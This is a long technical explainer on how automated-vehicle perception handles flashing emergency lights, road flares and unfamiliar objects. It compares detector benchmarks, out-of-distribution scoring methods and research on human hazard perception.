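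The table compares the standard detectors with the denoiser and retrained detector on the YouTube frames. The range is the highest score minus the lowest.

| Detector | Average confidence | Range | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.23 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.53 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

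The headline gains, a 0.20 rise in average confidence and a range narrower by 0.33, are averages for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. SSD improved much less, and its range widened slightly. YOLOv3's scores became far steadier, but fewer of them were above 0.8, so a vehicle with a threshold of 0.8 would lose the car more often than before.

Extra training produced nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain, raising the average to 0.80 without the denoiser and adding no processing time. This is encouraging for carmakers, who can collect real night-time images of emergency vehicles from their fleets.

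These figures don't include false alarms. A detector that gave everything a higher score would also do better on these measures, and the combining step can pass on false detections from both detectors. The test videos also came from the same YouTube collection as some of the denoiser's training images, which makes the test less independent.

The researchers report a speed of roughly 30 to 50 frames a second, depending on the detector and graphics card. With YOLOv3 on the slower of their two cards, the denoiser and retrained detector took 26 ms per frame, not counting the original detector's 21 ms. Running all three in sequence on one card would take 47 ms per frame, or about 21 frames a second.

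### From the recordings to real crashes

Feldman and colleagues started from 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. On the project page for the 2024 version, Feldman, Shams and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect caused those crashes. They had no access to Tesla's detectors or the crash footage, and they couldn't explain why the cars' radar had not prevented the crashes. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that he didn't know whether the weakness still existed, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*.

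A carmaker's detector could be better or worse than the four in the study. It may have been trained on thousands of night scenes with patrol cars, and it may process several frames together, which would help when some of them are dark or washed out. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary detectors can lose a nearby car behind flashing lights, but they can't show how often this happens in any vehicle on the road. Carmakers could find out fairly easily by running similar recordings through their own software, and they could publish the scores.

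The researchers sent their findings to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing. This confirms a problem in real vehicles, but the agency named no product or cause. The problem may not have been detection, because a driver-assistance system can respond badly to a patrol car it has detected correctly.

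Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. Feldman and colleagues also see a security risk, since someone could use such lights deliberately. But light bars on patrol cars are an ordinary part of traffic, and Tesla didn't address them in its reply.

### Recognising that the lights are active

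An automated vehicle also has to recognise the lights. Lidar can locate a fire engine even when its lights disrupt the camera image, but it can't tell whether they are flashing. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists flashing lights among the things driverless vehicles have failed to recognise and respond to. The agency doesn't say whether the software missed the lights or detected them and responded wrongly.

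A single frame can show that a lamp is lit, but it takes several frames to tell whether the lamp is flashing, or whether a dark lamp is off or between flashes. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues, 2022) reports that in recordings from the self-driving company Aurora, all the lamps on an active emergency vehicle were dark at once in 8.2% of frames.

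Their system takes vehicles that the tracker has already found and crops each one from the camera image, skipping any less than 18 pixels wide. With the lens from the earlier examples, a patrol car would reach that width at about 210 m. A small neural network then estimates from each crop whether the vehicle is an emergency vehicle with a lamp lit. The system stores the last 25 results for each vehicle and labels the vehicle active if there are at least 6 results and more than half are positive.

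The majority rule improved precision by about 10% and reduced recall by only 0.5% compared with accepting any positive frame. Requiring 70% positive frames instead reduced recall by 20%. The researchers published only relative changes, so the system's actual precision and recall are unknown.

The rule also delays detection. If a parked patrol car switches on its lights after the system has stored 25 negative results, the label changes only after 13 positive ones. At 30 frames a second this takes 0.43 s, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 13 m. A single lamp that is repeatedly lit for ten frames and then dark for ten would make the label keep switching on and off even if the network made no mistakes, because any 25 frames contain between 10 and 15 lit ones. Most emergency vehicles avoid this because they carry several lamps that flash at different times.

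More recent work has improved the single-frame step. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) collected 3,049 images of European emergency vehicles and drew boxes around the lit lamps instead of the vehicles. They also brightened blue and bluish-white pixels before detection. Their detector reached 94.9% precision and 94.1% recall when finding one lamp counted as finding the vehicle.

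They then parked a car with a small blue lamp at measured distances from their cameras. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found the lamp.

| Distance | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 98.3% | 100% |
| 40 m | 63.4% | 99.2% |
| 50 m | 22.9% | 93.1% |
| 60 m | 6.4% | 59.3% |
| 70 m | 0% | 31.2% |
| 80 m | – | 1.4% |

A vehicle could treat a flashing lamp as a reason to slow down even when it can't detect the car underneath. The flash that hides a patrol car's bodywork also makes its lamp stand out. Darkness makes the lamp easier to detect too, although it made the car harder to detect in the PaniCar experiments.

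The detection range is still short. Under a majority rule like Aurora's, this lamp would count as active out to about 40 m by day and 60 m at night. Even 60 m is enough only for a car travelling at up to 21.5 m/s. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues argue that a few positive frames would be enough to alert a driver, which would extend the range but cause more false alarms. A full-size light bar and a narrower lens than their 180° fisheye cameras should also extend the range.

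Their precision may not hold in ordinary traffic. The images came from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, so they contain far more blue lamps than a normal drive would. Fan and colleagues had criticised earlier datasets for the same reason, and only 3.4% of the vehicles in their own recordings were emergency vehicles. The method is also tuned to blue, while many American light bars include red, which is harder to pick out among tail lights.

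Research on traffic lights has made more use of video. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that recent studies increasingly use changes over time, including flashing, to identify a signal's state. In *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a network that uses several frames runs in real time on a chip inside the vehicle, so computing demands need not rule this out. Recognising a flashing signal still takes time, however. The system described in *aUToLights* (2023) does so only after a fixed delay and reports the light as off in some frames before then. Traffic lights are also easier to locate than patrol cars, because a map can store their positions, while a patrol car can stop anywhere.

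Aurora's false alarms came mostly from other lights, including brake lights in a queue, reflections of the sun and the flashing lights of construction vehicles. The team collected such cases and retrained the network to reject them. That was correct for a system meant to find police cars, ambulances and fire engines. But a flashing construction vehicle can also mark a closed lane, so the automated vehicle needs another way to recognise that warning.

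## Road flares and other objects missing from the training data

Road flares and cones also mark closed lanes, but an object detector can report them only if its list of classes includes them. The detectors in the emergency-light experiments were trained on COCO, whose 80 classes include traffic lights, stop signs and fire hydrants but not road flares or traffic cones.

Engineers call this closed-set recognition because the detector must assign everything in the image to a listed class or to the background. An open-set system can also report an object as unknown.

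Training penalises a detector for drawing a box where the labels show nothing. If the training images contain road flares that nobody labelled, the detector learns to ignore them, as it ignores litter and reflections. If the images contain no flares at all, the detector's response depends on what a flare resembles, such as a traffic light or a tail light.

### How an unknown object gets a high confidence score

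For each candidate box, the network computes a raw score *z* for every class. Many detectors then turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A detector that can only choose between traffic light, car and background must assign them probabilities that add up to 1, even when none of them fits. If a road flare gets scores of 5, 2 and 1 respectively, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The probability of a traffic light is then 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94, well above a detection threshold of 0.5.

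A real traffic light might score 10, 7 and 6. Softmax gives it 0.94 as well, because it uses only the differences between the scores. The flare's lower scores were a sign that it fitted every class poorly, but softmax discarded that information.

Faster R-CNN and SSD use softmax, while RetinaNet and YOLOv3 convert each class score to a probability separately. With separate conversion, all the probabilities can be low, and the flare then gets no box. This avoids a false label but leaves the vehicle without a warning. A false label may not help much either, since the software might discard a "traffic light" on a freeway where the map shows none.

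### Four pixels and a large glow

A camera with the same 50° view but an image only 1,280 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,370 pixels. At 105 m, a 0.3 m flare lying across the road covers only about 4 pixels, and a 0.9 m cone about 12. Many detectors divide the image into cells of at least 8 by 8 pixels, so the flare fills a small part of one cell. The flare doesn't cover 12 pixels until the car is 34 m away.

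The glow is much larger. If scattered light spreads over 1° of the view, it forms a disc about 24 pixels wide, covering some 450 pixels. This could give an early warning. *Provident vehicle detection at night for advanced driver assistance systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2022) points out that human drivers use the light from an oncoming car's headlamps to anticipate where the car will appear, while detectors rely on directly visible objects.

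But the flare's position is hard to judge from its glow. If the camera is 1.4 m above a flat road, a flare at 105 m appears about 18 pixels below the horizon. The bottom of its glow is 12 pixels lower, which corresponds to a point on the road only 63 m away. The glow is also about as wide as a patrol car at 105 m, so the software could mistake it for a vehicle blocking the lane.

*Method for Visual Detection and Position Estimation of Road Flares* (2024), a patent document, addresses this problem with a detection model that learns to recognise an outer region for the glow and an inner region for the flare itself. The model reports a flare only in the inner region, and only if that region lies within a recognised glow. It reports no object in the rest of the glow. In the example, basing the position on the inner region would avoid the 42 m error.

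The abstract gives no test results and doesn't name an owner. Tail lights and street lamps also have a bright core inside a halo, so the model would have to learn from examples how to distinguish them from flares. At long range, the saturated core can be larger than the flare, which brings back some of the position error. An officer laying flares may also stand within the glow, so another part of the software must still search that area for people.

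Older patents relied more on explicit rules. *Road flare detection* estimates how likely an object is to be a flare from its colour, its brightness and whether it is moving relative to the road, but the tail lights of a parked car are also red, bright and stationary. *Real-time road flare detection using templates and appropriate color spaces* includes a test for pixels whose red value exceeds a limit. A white headlamp that saturates the red, green and blue pixels also passes that test, so other tests have to reject it.

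### Smoke and fire

The magnesium-based flares that police traditionally use burn for 15 to 30 minutes and produce smoke and fumes, according to the US National Institute of Justice. An hour-long closure therefore needs at least two rounds, and burnt-out flares may lie beside fresh ones.

Smoke and fire have no firm edges, so people disagree about where to draw the box. One person might draw a box 3 m wide and 3 m high around the dense part of a plume. Another might include the thin haze, with a box 5 m by 4 m that encloses the first. The overlap is 9 m² out of a combined 20 m², or 0.45, which is below the common threshold of 0.5 for a match. A detector that reproduced the first person's box exactly would therefore not match the second person's label.

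Labelling individual pixels removes the need for bounding boxes, but annotators still have to decide how thin smoke must be to count as air. Smoke also changes shape between frames and takes on the colour of nearby lights. Estimating how far the camera can see through the smoke may be more useful, because a car can safely drive through smoke unless it hides something like another vehicle.

### Scores that flag an unknown object

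The simplest check flags an object as unknown if its largest softmax probability is low. It works when several classes have similar scores. In the earlier example, however, the flare and the real traffic light both get 0.94, so no threshold can separate them.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The real traffic light has an energy of −10.07 and the flare −5.07, so a threshold of −7 would flag only the flare. The method fails when an unfamiliar object produces high raw scores, which ordinary training does nothing to prevent.

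Another approach compares features, the numbers a network computes just before the class scores. Engineers record the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for each class in the training data. They can then calculate the Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector *f* from each class:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For a class with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. The nearest-neighbour method instead measures the distance to the most similar training examples. Both methods depend on what the features capture. A network trained only to separate traffic lights from cars and people may give a road flare almost the same features as a traffic light.

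These checks need a box or a whole image to score, and a detector that ignores a flare provides no box. Anomaly segmentation avoids this by scoring every pixel. One possible score is the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. It is also high along ordinary borders between classes. A pixel with a probability of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for kerb has an entropy of 0.69, although nothing there is unusual.

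A distant flare is also hard to separate from false alarms because an image has so many pixels. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags more than 900 ordinary pixels, while the flare at 105 m covers about four. Software can remove small isolated patches, but that would remove the flare too.

### Monitors that run while the vehicle drives

A run-time monitor calculates a score for each camera image and raises an alarm when the scene looks unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that needs no access to the vehicle's own detector. A vision foundation model, a large network trained on varied images, converts each image into a feature vector. A second model, a normalizing flow, learns how common different vectors are in the training images.

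The flow uses a reversible function *g* to transform the training vectors so that they follow a standard normal distribution *N*. The density of a new vector is then

p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for the way *g* stretches or compresses the space. A low density means that the training images contained little like the new one.

The researchers trained the monitor on Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street scenes, and compared it with older methods. One of these, GradNorm, uses the gradients that would adjust a network during training. The table gives the probability that each monitor rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

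| Monitor | Real objects on the road | Artificial objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Foundation model with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test design may partly explain the energy score's poor results. The older methods ran on a segmentation network and had to give each whole image a single score, and a small object hardly changes that score.

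The best monitor's performance depended on combining its foundation model, Grounding DINO, with a particular method of modelling the features. With simpler methods, Grounding DINO scored only 0.58 to 0.76 on the artificial objects. Keser and colleagues compared many combinations on the same test images, so the best monitor's scores are probably somewhat inflated.

When set to accept 95% of familiar images, this monitor also accepted 16% of the images with real objects on the road. At 30 frames a second, rejecting the other 5% of familiar images would cause an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, so a vehicle would have to combine the results over time before acting on them.

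Night driving makes the results harder to interpret. At the same threshold, the monitor correctly flagged 98% of real night images as unfamiliar, since its training images showed daytime streets. A carmaker would have to train it on ordinary night driving as well. The study didn't test whether it could then pick out a line of road flares among headlamps and street lamps.

Keser and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar images lead to more errors. They tested a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, using road scenes from India. The average overlap between its predictions and the correct regions was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor's rating is therefore related to errors, but keeping only the most familiar images gives a modest gain, and a moving car can't skip three-quarters of its frames.

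An alarm for the whole image doesn't identify the hazard or its position. A Level 2 system could use it to alert the driver, but a Level 4 system would have to decide whether to slow down or stop without knowing what caused the alarm.

### Detectors that accept text

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list of classes with phrases. One network converts part of an image into a vector *v*, and another converts a phrase such as "burning road flare" into a vector *t*. Training on pictures and text brings matching pairs close together. The detector can then compare an object with each phrase by cosine similarity:

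cos(v, t) = v · t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

If a detector accepts text, engineers can add an object by typing its name, without retraining. Grounding DINO works this way, although Keser and colleagues used only its image features. Justia's *Patents Assigned to GM* lists an automated driving system with one network for image vectors and another for text vectors.

Somebody still has to think of the right phrase to put on the detector's list. If the list contains "traffic light" and "tail light" but no kind of flare, the detector may again match a flare to one of those phrases. Captioned pictures of road flares are probably mostly close-ups, so a detector that recognises a flare at 5 m may miss a distant one that covers four pixels.

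A vision-language model can describe a scene without being given a list of phrases. *Visual language models for perception* (O'Hara and Quinn, 2024), a patent held by the self-driving company Aurora, describes a method that passes a vehicle's camera data to such a model. The patent doesn't show that Aurora's vehicles use this method on the road.

### Adding a class for road flares

A carmaker can also add road flares to the list, collect images of them and retrain the detector. This should help with flares that look like the new examples, and it is worth doing because flares affect traffic. In night-time field tests in the AAA Foundation's *Protecting Roadside Workers*, many more drivers moved out of the lane beside a tow truck when it had flares as well as its night light pattern than when it had the light pattern alone.

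However, the term "road flare" covers objects that look quite different. Indiana's transport department uses electric flares that attach to cones and can light up in sequence, according to its *Pi-Lit LED Sequential Road Flares*. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucks have a triangle-shaped problem* lists fusees (burning sticks), liquid-burning flares and reflective triangles among the warning devices for stopped trucks. A detector trained only on burning sticks may miss the other devices.

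New warning devices will also appear. A driverless truck has nobody to set out triangles, so Aurora and Waymo asked US regulators in 2023 to allow warning beacons on the cab instead. A detector with a new flare class would still have no class for these beacons. It might label a beacon as a flare, which would be wrong but useful, but it might also mistake a red bicycle lamp for a flare and cause the vehicle to brake.

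Designers can reduce the problem by having the system detect objects under a broad class before it tries to identify them. The robotaxi company Motional runs a second network that adds detail to existing detections, for example by identifying a vehicle as an emergency vehicle. A similar system could first report "object on the road" and then try to identify the object as a flare. If it couldn't identify the object, it would still treat it as an obstacle, provided the first network had detected it.

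Software that estimates which space is occupied can also help a car avoid an object without identifying it. But a road flare takes up almost no space, and a car that steers around one flare may still drive into the lane the flares close off.

### What fleet data can add

Carmakers can search recordings from customers' cars for rare objects. Suppose a fleet drives 40 million km a day and passes a line of road flares once every million km. It will pass 40 lines a day, or nearly 15,000 a year, which is plenty for training. An object that turns up once every 10 billion km will appear only about once every 250 days.

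The cars can't upload everything, so software on board must choose which recordings to save. If it saves a recording only when the detector reports something unusual, it will miss flares that the detector ignores. It can catch some of these by also saving recordings when the driver brakes suddenly, the car's path departs from the stored map or a run-time monitor raises an alarm.

Distant flares are also difficult for people to label. A patent application from Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company, describes a method that could help. According to its abstract on Justia, the method compares detections from two vehicles viewing the same scene and uses one vehicle's detections to supplement the other's. A car 20 m from a flare could then provide the label for a car 105 m away. A single car could also use its close view of a flare to label its own earlier frames, taken from farther away.

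An end-to-end model could learn from recorded driving to leave a lane marked with flares, even if it has no object class for them. In most recordings, though, other cars will be changing lanes, so the model may learn to follow them and ignore the flares. It could then fail on an empty freeway. Engineers can check for this by editing the other cars out of a recording and seeing whether the planned path still leaves the lane.

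Even if the detector is trained on many flares, the vehicle still needs a rule for responding to them. *Real-time road flare detection using templates and appropriate color spaces* lists several responses, including slowing down, following another vehicle and using hazard markers instead of lane markings to estimate the lane boundaries. The right response depends on the rest of the scene. For example, the vehicle should leave more room when it passes a car on the shoulder with one flare behind it, while a diagonal row of flares across a lane means the lane is closed.

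## How human drivers read an unusual scene from context

A driver who rounds a freeway bend at night and sees a red glow and a row of brake lights will usually ease off the accelerator before identifying the source of the glow. It could be a road flare, a tail light or a burning car, and for the first few seconds it hardly matters which. The driver has recognised that traffic is stopping, expects parked vehicles and people on foot, and has probably guessed that there has been a crash.

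An invented example shows why acting on such weak evidence makes sense. Suppose one stretch of freeway in 1,000 has a closed lane, so the odds of a closure ahead are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much more common each cue is at a closure than elsewhere. If a red glow low on the road is 50 times as common and a row of brake lights is four times as common, the odds rise to about 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. If the driver then notices an empty lane beside the queue, a cue ten times as common at closures, the odds become about 2 to 1, or 67%. The multiplication assumes that the cues are independent, but brake lights and queues usually occur together, so the true figure would be lower.

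A probability of 17% justifies slowing down a little, but not an emergency stop. Under the same assumptions as before, easing from 30 to 25 m/s shortens the stopping distance from 105 m to about 77 m, and it delays the car by only a few seconds if the road turns out to be clear. An object detector with a threshold of 0.5 discards each weak detection separately, even when several point to the same closure. Designers could pass the weak detections to the planner and let it slow the car gently, which is much less dangerous than braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

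### What a driver takes from one glance

People can grasp the overall meaning of a scene, which psychologists call its gist, from a very brief view. Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long observers had to see an image to classify it. Observers reached 75% accuracy with exposures of 19 to 67 ms, depending on the task, and did best at about 100 ms. They needed less time to judge a general property, such as whether they could move through the scene, than to tell whether it showed a mountain or a lake.

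In *Recognition of natural scenes from global properties*, the same researchers propose that people can classify a scene from properties such as depth and navigability without first picking out objects. If so, a driver could notice that the road ahead no longer looks open before recognising any cones. However, this is an inference from research on natural scenes, and a dark freeway provides much less visual information.

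The brain keeps processing an image after it disappears, so a short exposure doesn't mean a fast reaction. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026), in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization*, recorded the brain activity of 16 people watching dashcam videos. From 142 ms after a hazard appeared, the recordings predicted its presence better than the motion in the video alone did. Recordings reveal ordinary categories of objects and scenes about as early, even though whether something is a hazard depends on its surroundings. The researchers give the example of a moose, which is dangerous only if it is too close to the road.

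Drivers need longer to decide what to do about a hazard than to notice it. In an experiment described in MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 people watched snippets of dashcam video and pressed a brake pedal if they saw a hazard. The next snippet was shorter after a right answer and longer after a wrong one, until the researchers knew how much video each person needed. In a second test, the participants turned a wheel to show which way they would swerve.

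| Age group | Video needed to detect a hazard | Video needed to choose a direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

At 30 m/s, a car covers 18 m in 605 ms. These times don't include looking up from a phone or moving a foot to the brake, which matters for a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road. MIT News cites studies in which drivers who were already watching took about 1.5 s to avoid a hazard after detecting it. If a driver starts braking only after 1.5 s, the stopping distance from 30 m/s is 120 m, which is 15 m longer than the yardstick.

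Drivers make up for slow reactions by predicting where hazards will appear. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, showed 24 young drivers 360 ms excerpts from 174 videos of collisions and near misses, and asked them to click where a hazard was most likely. Accuracy improved most between excerpts taken 2 s and 0.5 s before the first visible sign of a collision. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 m in 2 s. At that speed, a road flare placed 150 m before a parked car gives 5 s of warning, provided the driver understands it.

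### Objects in the wrong place

Expectations also affect which objects people notice. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed 96 students 247 slides made from drawings of settings such as streets, kitchens and farms. Before each slide, the student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". The scene then appeared for 150 ms, too briefly for a second eye movement. A dot marked where an object had been, and the student said whether that object was the one named.

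In most slides, an object broke at least one rule of ordinary scenes. A hydrant might float in the air, stand in a kitchen, sit on a mailbox or be larger than a building. The students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal settings and 45.0% of those that broke a rule.

Students who simply said no to anything odd would also have missed more of these objects. The researchers therefore calculated d′, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a habit of answering yes or no:

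d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, a hit rate of 75.1% and a false-alarm rate of about 17% give a d′ of 0.68 + 0.94 = 1.62, which was the value for objects in normal settings. It fell to 1.14 when an object broke one rule, 0.78 when it broke two and 0.54 when it broke three.

A hydrant in a kitchen was no harder for the students to detect than one on top of a mailbox in a street, even though hydrants belong on streets. The students had evidently registered where objects should be as well as which objects to expect. Similarly, patrol cars are common on freeways but rarely stand sideways across a lane, so context may make a patrol car parked that way harder to recognise at first glance, even for a person.

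Hollingworth and Henderson disputed this reading in 1998. When they controlled more strictly for guessing, objects that suited the scene lost their advantage. Some of the effect that Biederman and colleagues found may have come from what the students thought likely rather than what they saw. The distinction matters less for a driver, because expectations can delay braking whether they affect what the driver sees or only what the driver assumes. A driver approaching a parked car can also glance at it many times, while the students had one glance.

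### What experience adds

Drivers learn what to expect in different places, and hazard-perception tests try to measure this skill. In the official British test, candidates watch video clips and respond when they see a hazard developing. They earn more points for responding earlier within a set period. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* reports that people who had held a licence for at least ten years scored an average of 55.6 out of 100 on clips from the official test materials, while learners and people who had not started learning scored 48.3. A laboratory study, *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, found a much larger gap, with novices taking an average of 3.58 s to respond and experienced drivers 1.32 s.

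When a test times how quickly drivers press a button, a fast response doesn't show what they responded to, and a cautious driver may press sooner without seeing more. Crundall, in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016), avoided both problems by cutting each clip to a black screen just before the hazard. Participants then said what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. In the first experiment, 15 experienced drivers scored 77.8% and 15 novices scored 54.1%.

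The second experiment, with 21 drivers in each group, also varied when the screen went black. Drivers averaged 56.9% when the clip ended as the first clue appeared, and 88.1% when it ended at the latest cut, about 1.25 s later. Experienced drivers scored 79.9% overall and novices 69.5%.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. All the participants were students, and in the first experiment the experienced group had been driving for only 1.6 years longer on average. In the second, the gap in experience was wider, at 4.6 years, but the difference in scores was less than half as large.

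*Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) lists several other studies in which experienced drivers predicted hazards better than less experienced drivers. Experienced drivers usually do better on reaction-time tests too, although one study of British, Spanish and Chinese drivers found no such difference. The review also reports that people who pass a hazard perception test at the first attempt have a lower crash risk than those who need three or more attempts.

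Raftery and Wundersitz note that tests that use real footage may show only daylight driving. The evidence that experience helps drivers at a line of road flares at night is therefore indirect.

Part of the advantage comes from where drivers look. *Self-explaining roads* describes a study in which all drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only experienced drivers also looked at inconspicuous objects that were crucial to driving. At a closure, a novice might look at the light bar and overlook the first cone. Novices may also respond late to hazards they have seen. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* reports that many studies found novices detected hazards as quickly as experienced drivers, while others found that novices took longer to respond after detecting them.

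### Reading a flare line or a work zone

It is hard to tell from a list of objects whether a lane is closed, because that depends on how the objects are arranged. Ten cones close a lane if they stand in a diagonal row across it, but not if they are stacked on a truck. In *The Perception of Relations*, Hafri and Firestone review evidence that human vision registers relations between objects automatically, much as it does colour and shape. The table lists some of the cues that drivers combine in such a scene.

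| Cue | What it tells a driver | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A diagonal row of cones or road flares, called a taper | The lane is ending, and traffic should move to the side the row leads towards | Passing cars may have knocked some over, or a crew may have left them behind |
| Cars ahead braking or changing lanes | Something may be blocking the lane, even if it is still out of sight | Drivers also change lanes for an exit |
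| An officer's raised palm or sweeping arm | Stop, or go that way, whatever the lane markings show | The gesture may be for another driver |
| Workers or firefighters on foot | Someone may step into the open lane | Parked vehicles can hide other people |
| An empty lane beside a queue | The lane is probably closed farther on | It may be an exit lane, or drivers may have merged early |

A person can often resolve conflicting cues by working out why they are there. If two fallen cones leave a gap in a taper wide enough for a car, a driver still knows that somebody put out the row to close the lane. The cause also suggests what else to expect, such as an ambulance coming from behind after a crash or a closure that may continue for kilometres at road works.

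An officer's gesture needs the most interpretation. The same sweep of the arm can mean "go" for one driver and "wait" for another, depending on where the officer is facing. The gesture also overrides usually reliable cues, including a green light. Drivers who aren't sure can slow down and look for eye contact, or begin to move and watch how the officer reacts.

### How neural networks use context

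Neural networks also learn from an object's surroundings, because training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the correct label, including patterns in the background. If nearly all the cars in the training images stand on asphalt, asphalt will tend to raise the score for a car. This is useful at long range, where a patrol car covers few pixels and its position on a road helps distinguish it from a sign or a shed.

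The same reliance on context can mislead a network when the setting changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave the example of cows, which image classifiers recognised in a pasture but often missed on a beach. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted objects into photographs where they didn't belong. Object detectors often missed the pasted object, and its presence sometimes changed the labels of objects elsewhere in the picture.

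The students in the 1982 experiment also had trouble with objects that didn't fit, so people partly share this weakness. But an out-of-place object did not make them worse at detecting a normal object in the same scene. If a driving system has the same problem as those detectors, a wreck at an odd angle could affect its detection of an ordinary car nearby. Engineers can test for this by adding a wreck to recorded images and comparing the detections before and after.

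Texture can mislead a network too. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50, then a standard network, about 22%. Training ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised its share to about 81%.

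These results are now outdated, since Google's much larger ViT-22B chose the shape about 87% of the time in 2023. The early studies still show that a network can reach high accuracy by using cues that people would ignore, but they can't show which cues a current driving system uses. A test with images of cats and elephants also reveals little about whether a network can interpret a row of cones.

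Vision-language models could bring in more of the knowledge that drivers use, because they train on text as well as images, and text often describes crashes and road works. Two papers test these models on road hazards. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) concerns latent hazards in Bangladesh, the kind that a defensive driver anticipates. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) examines how stable the models' hazard judgements are. It also cites work from 2025 on an "overreaction problem" in how the models recognise emergencies.

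If researchers counted only the hazards a model found, a model that overreacts would look better than it is. Suppose a model flags 95% of hazardous clips but also 80% of safe ones, so it would slow the car for almost everything. Its d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. A model that flags 75% of hazardous clips and 17% of safe ones misses more hazards, but its d′ is 1.62, about twice as high.

To compare a model fairly with human drivers, researchers could give it the same clips used in the human tests, cut them at the same moment and ask what happens next. They should use video rather than a single picture, because Raftery and Wundersitz found that tests which leave the last frame on the screen don't separate novices from experienced drivers. Anyone can find the clues with time to study the frame. Researchers should also time the model's answer, since a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m if the model takes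 2 s to respond.

After the 2024 tests of emergency lights, David Doria of the car-parts maker Magna said that automated systems' ability to handle such situations implicitly was "still far from the level of a human", as quoted in The Autopian's *Flashing Lights Can Also Cause Cars To Have ‘Digital Epileptic Seizures’*. He gave no measurement of the gap there, and models have advanced a good deal since.

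### Where drivers fail

Emergency lights can hide people from human drivers as well as from cameras. This complicates the argument that cameras should be enough because people drive with their eyes alone. In *Flashing Emergency Lights*, Bullough, Miller and colleagues (2022) parked three police vehicles side by side outdoors and placed a silhouette of an officer at random positions among them. Observers in stationary vehicles looked for the silhouette by day, at night on dry pavement and at night on wet pavement. The researchers varied the brightness and flash rate of the lights and whether the three vehicles flashed together.

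At night, the observers found the officer sooner when the lights were dimmer, flashed more slowly or flashed in sync. Dimmer lights also caused less glare. But the observers rated brighter and faster lights as more conspicuous, and by day brighter lights made them more confident about driving past. A police department therefore has to balance warning drivers from far away against letting them see an officer up close. Lights that dim automatically at night would make this trade-off easier.

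The problem may be worse on the road than in the experiment. The observers were sitting still and knew to look for an officer, while a driver also has to steer and may not expect anyone on foot. A reader's comment on The Autopian's article fits the results, though it is only an anecdote. The reader describes slowly passing a crash at night in the rain and nearly hitting an officer in a reflective orange raincoat, whom the strobes had made invisible.

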